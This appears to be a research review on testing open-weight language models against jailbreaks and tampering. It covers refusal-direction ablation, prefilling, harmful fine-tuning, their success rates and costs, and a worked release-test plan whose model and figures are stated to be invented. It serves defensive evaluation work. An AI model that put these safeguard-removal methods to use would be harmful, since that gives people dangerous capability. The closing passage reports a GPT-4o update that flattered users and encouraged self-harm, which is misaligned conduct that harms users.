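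How reliable an average is depends on what the tester wants to infer from it. As a measurement of one particular model, it is very precise: with 20 answers to each of more than 3,000 prompts, sampling error is only about 0.15 percentage points. As a measurement of the data recipe, it is much less precise. The recipes' averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a single model's average typically lies 3.44 points from its recipe's. The reliability is therefore

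3.5² / (3.5² + 3.44²) ≈ 0.51

Comparing two recipes using one model from each gave the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Using three pretraining runs per recipe would cut the error to 1.99 points and raise the reliability to about 0.76.

The prompt scores are too high because the judge, WildGuard, often mistook refusals for compliance when the request contained a jailbreak. In an audit of 400 answers, it labelled 55% as compliant, after weighting, while two human annotators labelled 30% as compliant. Correcting for this lowers the average score across all models from 52.8% to 27.8%. The correction hardly changes the correlations, because it multiplies every model's rates by the same factor within each of the two sources of prompts. But a developer who compared the uncorrected prompt results with tampering results from a stricter judge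 would underestimate how much the tampering had increased compliance. The audit was too small to show whether the judge makes more mistakes on some data recipes than on others.

Shared errors can also break the formula's assumption. Models from the same pretraining run often give nearly identical answers, so a judge that mislabels one model's answer will probably mislabel the other's. This would make the models look more alike than they are. To check this, the annotators labelled 1,200 answers from four models. The correlation was higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs, by 0.156 with the annotators' labels and by 0.203 with the judge's. Most of the difference therefore seems to be real, although the interval around the annotators' figure is wide (0.036 to 0.294).

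### Refusal ablation in the same models

In an appendix, Chang and colleagues removed the refusal direction from twelve of their models, four from each of three pretraining runs of one recipe. This is one of the few experiments to test both jailbreak prompts and ablation on models with the same data and safety training. They ablated each model twice, once using the direction from the same layer and token position in every model, and once using the location that a standard selection method picked for that model. The table gives the range of non-refusal rates across the four models from each run.

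| Pretraining run | Jailbreak prompts, no ablation | Plain harmful requests, no ablation | Plain requests, direction from a fixed location | Plain requests, direction from the model's own location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.9–51.2% | 22.1–24.8% | 43.4–50.5% | 94.8–97.0% |
| 2 | 46.8–50.6% | 27.6–29.5% | 92.3–95.4% | 79.9–98.2% |
| 3 | 46.3–51.0% | 26.7–27.7% | 90.3–94.6% | 87.6–97.9% |

The ablation results show no clear relation to the prompt results. Jailbreak prompts worked about equally well on all three runs, but ablation from the fixed location worked about half as well on the first run as on the other two. A tester who tried only that location would have wrongly concluded that the first run was much more resistant, because the attack needed a different layer and position on that run.

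When each model is ablated at its own location, the correlation between its success rate under jailbreak prompts and its non-refusal rate after ablation is 0.16, calculated from the per-model figures. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Even with twelve independent models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and these twelve come from only three pretraining runs. There was also little variation to correlate, because the jailbreak success rates span five percentage points and all but one of the ablated models had non-refusal rates of at least 87%.

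The choice of settings caused far more error than random sampling did. For two of the models, both versions of the attack happened to remove the same direction, and their results differed by at most 0.3 points. For another model, changing the location raised the rate from 79.9% to 95.1%. An attacker who tried both versions on each model and kept the better one would have reached at least 91% on all twelve.

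Ablation may carry over between training runs better than individual jailbreaks do, because computing a new refusal direction for each model takes little work. The directions from different runs were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of −0.02, compared with 0.95 for models from the same run. Removing another run's direction had almost no effect unless the researchers first rotated it to match the target's activations. The best jailbreak template also usually changed from one run to the next.

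Chang and colleagues also linked jailbreak prompts to the refusal direction in these models. For each jailbreak prompt, they adjusted a model's activation along its refusal direction to match the strength in a model from another run. This closed about half the gap between the two models' patterns of successes and failures, where closing the whole gap would make them as similar as models from the same run. The result supports the view that many jailbreaks work partly by weakening the signal that ablation removes. Ablation raised the average non-refusal rate on the jailbreak prompts from 48.9% to 96.3%, which left little difference between prompts.

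### The same jailbreak under different system prompts

Changing only the system prompt can greatly alter a jailbreak's success rate. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested seven chat models, including several versions of Llama. They prepared each jailbreak against the model in its default state, then reused the same text under five other system prompts, each of which gave the model a Big Five personality trait. These system prompts had no safety purpose, and without a jailbreak the models refused every harmful request in every state.

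The jailbreaks came from three methods: PAIR; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm; and LAA, which uses the probabilities that the model assigns to its next tokens. LAA succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama-2-7B in its default state and on 58% when the system prompt gave the model a conscientious persona. On Llama-3.1-8B, one of the personas lowered AutoDAN's success rate from 54% to 2%. The researchers always took the model's most probable next token, so random sampling does not explain these changes.

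For 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five personas gave a higher success rate than the default. If the default were no different from the personas on average, at least one persona would still beat it five times in six, or in 17.5 of 21 cases, ignoring ties. The count therefore shows that default settings are rarely the worst case, even for jailbreaks that the researchers had prepared against them, but it does not show that they are unusually safe.

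No personality trait consistently raised attack success rates. The conscientious persona that added 56 points to LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B added 4 points to PAIR's and nothing to AutoDAN's. Park and colleagues also tried 15 role prompts shared online. The default success rate was 14%, and the role prompts changed it by between −10 and +50 points. A tester therefore cannot pick one system prompt in advance and assume it gives the highest success rate.

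These shifts are large enough to change which of two models looks safer, and they also complicate comparisons between jailbreaks and tampering. Arditi and colleagues' weight edit worked far better on Llama 2 once they dropped the default system prompt. If a developer tests jailbreaks with a system prompt and tampering without one, some of the difference in results will come from the system prompt.

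### Jailbreak resistance after ordinary fine-tuning

Jailbreak results also change when someone adapts a model for a legitimate purpose. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, then tested them with five jailbreak prompts. They compared six training objectives, the quantities that training tries to improve. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, for example, makes the model more likely to reproduce the example answers. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a second term that favours better answers over worse ones.

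After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the jailbreaks were about equally successful for all the training objectives tested, but the results diverged as training continued. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the success rate was 8.7% with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behaviour to some of the training prompts. The ORPO model was much less accurate on the task, scoring 60.0% compared with 73.5%.

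The paper concludes that two training objectives, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), make models most vulnerable, but its averages only partly support this. Across all five jailbreaks and all amounts of mathematics training, supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest jailbreak success rate, at 8.5%. The highest rate, 11.5%, was for an objective that penalises changes from the original model, which the paper credits with limiting vulnerability. On the other three subjects, every objective averaged between 10.8% and 12.4%, with overlapping intervals. The averages include short training runs, which could hide a difference that appears only with more training. The paper's clearest evidence for its conclusion comes from one jailbreak, DAN, in the mathematics experiment.

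The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of the training objective. ORPO and DPO both learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the worse ones. Any advantage of ORPO over supervised fine-tuning could therefore come from this extra safety information.

The researchers repeated the mathematics experiment on five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. After 25,000 tokens, the combined results for jailbreak resistance and accuracy grouped mainly by original model, but by 400,000 tokens they had begun to group by training objective. This suggests that when a developer publishes weights, a prompt test of the published model becomes less informative about fine-tuned versions as they receive more training. All the training was for legitimate tasks, so the low success rates are weak evidence of how models would behave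 after harmful fine-tuning.

### When nearly every tampered model breaks

Measurement error does most to hide a correlation when the models barely differ. In TamperBench, for example, the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90 after their worst attack. Suppose that the true scores of a group of tampered models have a standard deviation of 0.01 and that the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.02. The reliability of the tampering score is then

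0.01² / (0.01² + 0.02²) = 0.0001 / 0.0005 = 0.2

Suppose also that these true scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the models' true resistance to prompts, and that the prompt score has a reliability of 0.95. The expected observed correlation is

0.8 × √(0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.35

Even a perfect relationship would appear as a correlation of only about 0.44. With 21 independent models, a correlation must reach about 0.43 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study of that size would usually miss the true correlation of 0.8. If the tampered models instead varied with a standard deviation of 0.10, with the same measurement error, the reliability would be 0.96 and the observed correlation about 0.76.

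A weak correlation among models that all break is therefore poor evidence that resistance to prompts and resistance to tampering are unrelated. This still should not reassure a developer, because in the example a prompt test could at best help predict whether a tampered model will score 0.87 or 0.89, and the safeguard has failed at either score.

The same problem arises when almost no attack succeeds, as with the prompt attacks on most of the eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues compared.

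A researcher who knows both reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliabilities' product. With the figures above, 0.35 / √0.19 gives back 0.8. But the division also multiplies any chance error in the correlation by about 2.3, so a small study would produce a very uncertain estimate. The correction also can't make up for a lack of real variation. Chang and colleagues had this problem with their smallest models, which had 150 million parameters and failed to refuse 78% of the time on average. Their success rates varied across prompts only about a third as much as those of the 1-billion-parameter models, which lowered the correlations between pretraining runs even after the correction for sampling noise.

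### Disagreement between measures of harm

Prompt and tampering results can also differ because they come from different benchmarks. In TamperBench, StrongREJECT scores correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with three other measures of harm.

If all four benchmarks measure the same property with some error, these correlations can stand in for the square root in Spearman's formula. If the true correlation between prompt resistance and tamper resistance is 0.8, a developer who scores the prompt attacks with StrongREJECT and the tampering attacks with one of the other three should expect to observe a correlation between 0.43 and 0.57. This calculation is rough, partly because the TamperBench figures are based on increases rather than final scores.

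The benchmarks may also measure different things. If a model became much more willing to give dangerous technical advice but barely changed its responses to requests for hate speech, benchmarks that weight these subjects differently would disagree even with no measurement error. Asking more questions of the same kind would reduce random error but would not remove this disagreement.

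## What a release test for open weights should include

Developers hold the weights, so they can attack them before release instead of inferring the effects of tampering from prompt results. OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. Wallace and colleagues object that this describes only the model as released.

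### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To remove refusals, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to almost 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also trained the model for biology, using specialist questions and a web browser, and for cybersecurity, using 264 hacking exercises from security competitions.

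They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. For the biology tests they used a version of o3 that does not refuse, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get through jailbreaks.

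Testing the released model can give misleading results. On one biology benchmark, which requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused to answer, but the tampered model scored above the experts. It still scored below them at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On the four biology benchmarks that OpenAI ran itself, the tampered model scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. On four other tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

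In cybersecurity, tampering made almost no difference. The original model never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as mismanaging time or misusing tools, and further training on hacking exercises did not fix these problems. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, but would not substantially advance it. OpenAI says this finding contributed to its decision to release the model. The researchers did not tamper with the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, and therefore how much it added, because their training data was limited,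 their tools were simple, and they did not put back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining.

OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise the method. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its account before publication. METR could propose only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI counts nine recommendations as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

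OpenAI adopted a recommendation to report refusal rates before and after tampering, and to distinguish failures caused by refusal from those caused by a lack of ability. It only partly met the request for clear criteria for the High level. It said it had set biology thresholds in advance, but did not tell METR what they were. Readers can therefore compare the tampered model with o3, but can't tell how close either came to a score that would have stopped the release.

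The Centre for Future Generations reports in *Can open-weight models ever be safe* that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss, in which attackers have removed the refusals, have appeared since its release. A test that assumed the refusals would stay intact would not have measured the behaviour of the versions many users ran.

### What other developers report and what officials ask for

Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten model families released between January and October 2025, choosing the most downloaded family from each of ten organisations. Six described some safety-related selection of training data. Only gpt-oss reported tampering tests, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance or a staged release. These counts measure only what developers disclosed, and a developer may have run tests that it did not report.

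Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, in August 2026. Meta said it had assessed the model before release under its own safety framework for open weights (The Indian Express, *Meta launches Muse Glimmer*, 2026). A copy of Meta's model card on Hugging Face, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, lists training to refuse harmful requests and assessments of chemical and biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the same three areas for a larger model. A list of risk areas doesn't show whether the testers altered the weights, which matters because the same biology test can give 0% or a score above the experts', depending on whether the testers removed the model's refusals first.

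Outside tests of open-weight models also often stop at prompts. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) attacked eight of these models for Cisco, which sells AI security products. Their average success rate was 13.1% with a single message and 64.2% over a conversation. Google's Gemma-3-1B had an above-average rate for single messages (15.3%) but the lowest for conversations (25.9%). These results are good evidence that a prompt test should include conversations, but they provide no evidence about tampering, even though anyone can download and alter all eight models.

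Official guidance has started to mention tampering. In its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, the European Union asks developers of the most capable models for safeguards that are robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks. In their comparison of earlier overviews, Casper and colleagues list one from the UK AI Security Institute (2025) that includes tampering evaluations. They cite a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration for governance and monitoring misuse. But the Centre for Future Generations says that developers still rely on their own judgement, without shared standards, when deciding whether to release weights.

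*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends testing at three levels before release: prompts, internal activations and weights. This would cover the main places where an attacker can intervene, but it leaves open how to score a model once its safeguards have been removed. Two published tools take different approaches to that scoring.

### Compliance multiplied by knowledge

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning or ablation and estimate what they call its effective dangerous capability:

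capability = compliance rate × accuracy on hazardous knowledge

The safety gap is the difference in a model's capability before and after an attack on the model. Open questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks measure compliance, and the multiple-choice test WMDP measures knowledge. For each WMDP question, whichever of the four answer letters the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer, even if the model would have refused.

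Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful biology requests before tampering and with up to 95% afterwards. Accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% to about 85%, and tampering barely changed it. Multiplying these accuracies by 95% compliance gives a capability score of 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. Nearly all the models scored below 0.05 before tampering, so those scores did not reflect the large difference in accuracy.

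The formula scores small or filtered models too high, because a model that knows nothing can still guess 25% of multiple-choice answers correctly and would score 0.24 at 95% compliance. We can correct for this by rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The smallest Llama model then scores 0.38 and the largest 0.76, so the score doubles between them instead of rising by about half, as it does under the original formula. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that multiplying compliance by accuracy may overestimate the danger if a model answers dangerous questions less competently than the harmless ones in WMDP.

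In tests, fine-tuning usually lowered the quality of answers to harmless open questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but multiple-choice accuracy did not show this loss. A fine-tuned model could therefore satisfy a utility constraint based only on multiple-choice questions and still write much worse than the original. Ablation had little effect on quality.

### Following a model throughout fine-tuning

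The second tool scores a model repeatedly during an attack. As Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, point out, a model that keeps its safeguard for 400 steps resists better than one that loses it by step 50, even if both end up the same. They fine-tune each model for 500 steps and test it every 100. At step t, the score is

TRS(t) = (1 − accuracy on hazardous biology) × general accuracy

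Integrating TRS over the run gives the tamper resistance integral. The published values, all between 0.14 and 0.36, appear to be averages over the run. Multiplying the two parts at each step prevents a model from scoring well by being safe at one step and capable at another.

Among eleven models, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini came first with 0.358, although it has no special defence against tampering. Llama-3-8B with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, while the undefended comparison model scored 0.316. That difference is too small to interpret, because each test used only 100 questions, which gives a single checkpoint's score a standard error of roughly 0.03. The comparison model was also Llama 3.1, whereas the defended model was built from Llama 3.

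The TAR model came last, scoring 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average error rate on hazardous biology was about 92%. Guessing would give 75%, so many of its wrong answers must have been failures to give a valid answer. A model that guessed on every test would score about 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.19, which is better than TAR.

A high integral can also mean that the model knew little hazardous biology before the attack, not that it resisted the attack. The curves are more useful than the single number for a release decision. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that performance sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, so a tester who measured only the last step could miss the most dangerous version of the model.

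### Whether the cost of removing a safeguard matters

Researchers disagree about how much effort to spend on measuring how well safeguards resist removal. One view is that testers should assume attackers can remove them. In TamperBench, attackers overcame the safeguards of all 21 models, and OpenAI brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero with what it called mild tuning. If every refusal safeguard fails, the useful questions are what the model can do without it and how much that adds to what attackers can already get from other models.

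This argument is stronger because attackers can share modified models. Even if a defence costs the first attacker a thousand dollars to remove, once they upload an uncensored copy, others can download it without paying to repeat the attack.

The opposing view comes from computer security, where engineers rate a system by the effort it takes to break. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers rather than impossible. Some safeguards do last longer than others, as data filtering did in *Deep Ignorance*. If testers assumed from the start that every safeguard would be removed, their test would give developers no credit for a longer-lasting one, and so no reason to build it.

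Casper and colleagues say that defences can at best make tampering onerous, because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. They also find that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but in tests by other teams, the best defences have withstood only several hundred steps. Part of this gap comes from the units, because one step usually uses several examples. At eight examples per step, 500 steps would cover 4,000 examples. Even resistance to thousands of steps may not help much, since they note that such an attack might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the need to find suitable training data would hinder attackers.

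The disagreement depends largely on what the attacker has to restore. Many people want a chat model that never refuses, often for harmless reasons, and some of them upload their results. Far fewer would retrain a filtered model on hazardous biology, and anyone who did so to cause harm would have good reason not to share the result. Later attackers may therefore be more likely to have to repeat the work when knowledge is missing than when a model has only been trained to refuse, although nobody has measured this. If a safeguard consists only of refusals, the test budget is better spent on measuring the model's capabilities. If a developer claims to have removed knowledge, the test also needs to measure how hard that knowledge is to restore, because the claim depends on it.

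Measuring only the risk each release adds can miss a large cumulative increase. If five successive releases each score 3 points higher than the best model available at the time, each adds little, but together they raise the level by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Both sides of the dispute therefore need a capability score from the tampered model and a fixed limit to compare it with.

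### A test plan for an 8-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer is about to publish an 8-billion-parameter chat model that scores 60% on a broad knowledge test. The developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests and filtered some hazardous biology out of its pretraining data. The model, the costs and the results below are invented.

Before any attack, the developer writes down the biology score that would stop the release, say 55%, and chooses a comparison model that anyone can already download. It also sets the utility constraint, under which an attack counts only if the model still scores at least 54% on the general test (90% of its original score) and still writes acceptable answers to harmless open questions. Publishing these choices would address METR's complaint about gpt-oss.

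The developer collects 300 harmful requests, using 100 to choose attack settings and the other 200 to report results. Reporting the best attack's score on the same requests used to choose it would overstate its success rate. Suppose that forty fine-tuning runs each had a true success rate of 85%. Measured on 100 requests, each rate would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the highest of forty independent measurements would be about 8 points too high on average. The bias is smaller in practice because the runs share the same requests, but testing the chosen attack on the other 200 requests removes it.

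The developer makes ten attempts at each request with every attack and with the unaltered model. The same judge grades all the answers, and people check a sample of its decisions. The developer runs each attack with and without the default system prompt and keeps the worse result.

| Attack | Requests broken | General score | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 60% | The published model rarely complies with plain requests |
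| Best prompts, including conversations | 14% | 60% | Users of an unaltered copy can get at least this much |
| Prefilling | 47% | 60% | Refusal depends heavily on how the answer begins |
| Limited latent perturbation | 52% | 60% | Stronger prompts than those found so far may exist |
| Refusal ablation | 88% | 59% | Anyone with modest skill can remove refusals without training |
| Benign fine-tuning | 21% | 61% | Honest users will weaken refusals by accident |
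| Harmful fine-tuning, best valid run | 94% | 56% | The refusal safeguard does not survive tampering |
| Harmful fine-tuning, most compliant run | 98% | 41% | None, because the run breaks the utility constraint |

The 14% result from prompt testing would be respectable for a model that users can reach only through an interface, but it would be 80 percentage points too low as a forecast for the downloaded model.

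For prefilling, the developer should try openings that fit the request rather than generic agreement. For ablation, it should choose the layer and token position specifically for this model, and also try removing more than one direction. It should limit the size of latent perturbations, as in the table, because unlimited ones succeed on nearly every model.

The fine-tuning search needs several random seeds, and more than one kind of harmful data because fine-tuning attacks can damage different stages of refusal. The developer tests the model at intervals during each run, as in *TamperTest*, and keeps the most harmful checkpoint that satisfies the utility constraint. The developer then combines the strongest attacks, for example by giving the ablated model the best jailbreak prompts, since an attacker could do the same.

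If an attack fails on all 200 requests, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/200, or 1.5%. That bound applies to the same attack on similar requests, but not to attacks the developer didn't try.

The developer then tests the capabilities of the strongest valid versions of the model, including the ablated one, because ablation usually does less damage to answer quality. It asks them 200 difficult questions about biology lab work without showing the answer options. It repeats the test with relevant documents available, since a filtered model may be able to use information it never learned, and again after further training in the subject.

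The unaltered model scores 6%, mostly because it refuses. It scores 31% with refusals removed, 38% with web search added, and 43% with both web search and specialist training. The comparison model scores 41% after the same treatment. The 2-point difference is well within the sampling error of about 5 points for 200 questions per model. The developer can conclude that the model is below its limit of 55% and adds no measurable capability to what is already available. If the developer had not tampered with the comparison model, it might have scored 30%, and the developer would have reported a 13-point increase.

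If the tampered model had scored 60%, it would have exceeded the limit, even if a comparison model had scored the same. The developer would then have to withhold the weights, or filter more of the data and retrain the model. More refusal training would not lower the score, because the test removes refusals before scoring the model.

### Harm against attacker cost

A table of success rates doesn't show how much computation each attack takes. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the share of requests on which an attack succeeds against the computation the attacker has used, and report the average computation needed to succeed on half of them. They apply this only to jailbreak prompts, but the same graph can include tampering.

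One of their comparisons shows why the attack that needs the least computation matters most. They used GCG, PAIR and a set of template jailbreaks to attack Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. The table gives the computation each attack needed to succeed on half the requests, in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Not reached | 189.0 |
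| PAIR | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| Templates | 21.2 | 24.5 |

The safety training made PAIR 43% more expensive but made GCG feasible. Templates were the cheapest method on both models, so an attacker who chose by cost would have paid about 16% more after the training.

To put prompts and tampering on one graph, a tester has to separate the cost of preparing an attack from the cost of using it. If preparation costs F and each request costs c, then n requests cost

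total = F + n × c

If finding a working jailbreak for the invented model costs 50 cents per request with no preparation, and ablation costs $5 to prepare plus 1 cent per request, ablation is cheaper overall from the eleventh request onward (5 / 0.49 ≈ 10.2). Someone with hundreds of questions would therefore tamper, though someone with only one might prefer a jailbreak. The preparation cost, F, is zero for anyone who downloads an already abliterated copy.

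The developer can then report the worst result available at each level of spending:

H(b) = the greatest harm from any attack that costs at most b and satisfies the utility constraint

For an attacker with 100 requests, the invented results look like this.

| Attacker's spending | Strongest addition at this level | Requests broken | Biology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Prefilling | 47% | 15% |
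| $6 | Refusal ablation | 88% | 31% |
| $10 | Web search | 88% | 38% |
| $170 | Harmful fine-tuning, forty runs | 94% | 38% |
| $20,000 | Specialist training in biology | 94% | 43% |

The two right-hand columns support different conclusions. The refusal safeguard costs $6 to remove, so the developer should not present it as protection for the published weights. Spending an extra $20,000 raises biological capability by only 5 points, which suggests that the model lacks much of the relevant knowledge and that specialist training does not easily supply it. If the score had jumped to 60% at $170, the filtering would have failed.

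The costs of an attack are less certain than its scores. An attacker who copies published settings needs one fine-tuning run instead of forty, while one who has to assemble specialist data may spend more on the data than on computing. The developer should state which of these costs it has included. It should also report whether each attack's score was still rising when the budget ran out, because in that case the test has not found the highest score the attack can reach.

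### Models served only through an interface

A developer that keeps its weights private can also learn from tampering with them. Removing refusals lets testers measure what the model can do on tasks it would normally refuse. Wallace and colleagues used the non-refusing version of o3 this way, and a developer could use the same method to learn how much harm could follow if all its refusals and filters failed. If the tampered model still can't perform a dangerous task, a new jailbreak is unlikely to make it succeed.

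Tampering tests also give some warning of prompt attacks that nobody has found yet, since fine-tuning usually worked at least as well as prompt attacks in the 65-model study by Che and colleagues. The developer should use several kinds of tampering here too, in case the model resists fine-tuning but not other attacks.

Prompt tests are still better for estimating actual misuse of a hosted model, because its users can't ablate a refusal direction and the developer can add filters, watch for abuse and close accounts. If the invented model were hosted, the 94% from harmful fine-tuning would greatly overstate what its users could obtain.

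If a company lets customers fine-tune its model without releasing the weights, the release test needs to include benign and harmful fine-tuning, run through the same data checks that customers would face. Casper and colleagues describe a fine-tuning service as a possible stage before an open release. They suggest that the developer would usually leave the training data unrestricted at that stage, to see how people would misuse the model once they had the weights. The developer can still withdraw the service if the results are bad. OpenAI could reverse its April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm, but no developer can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
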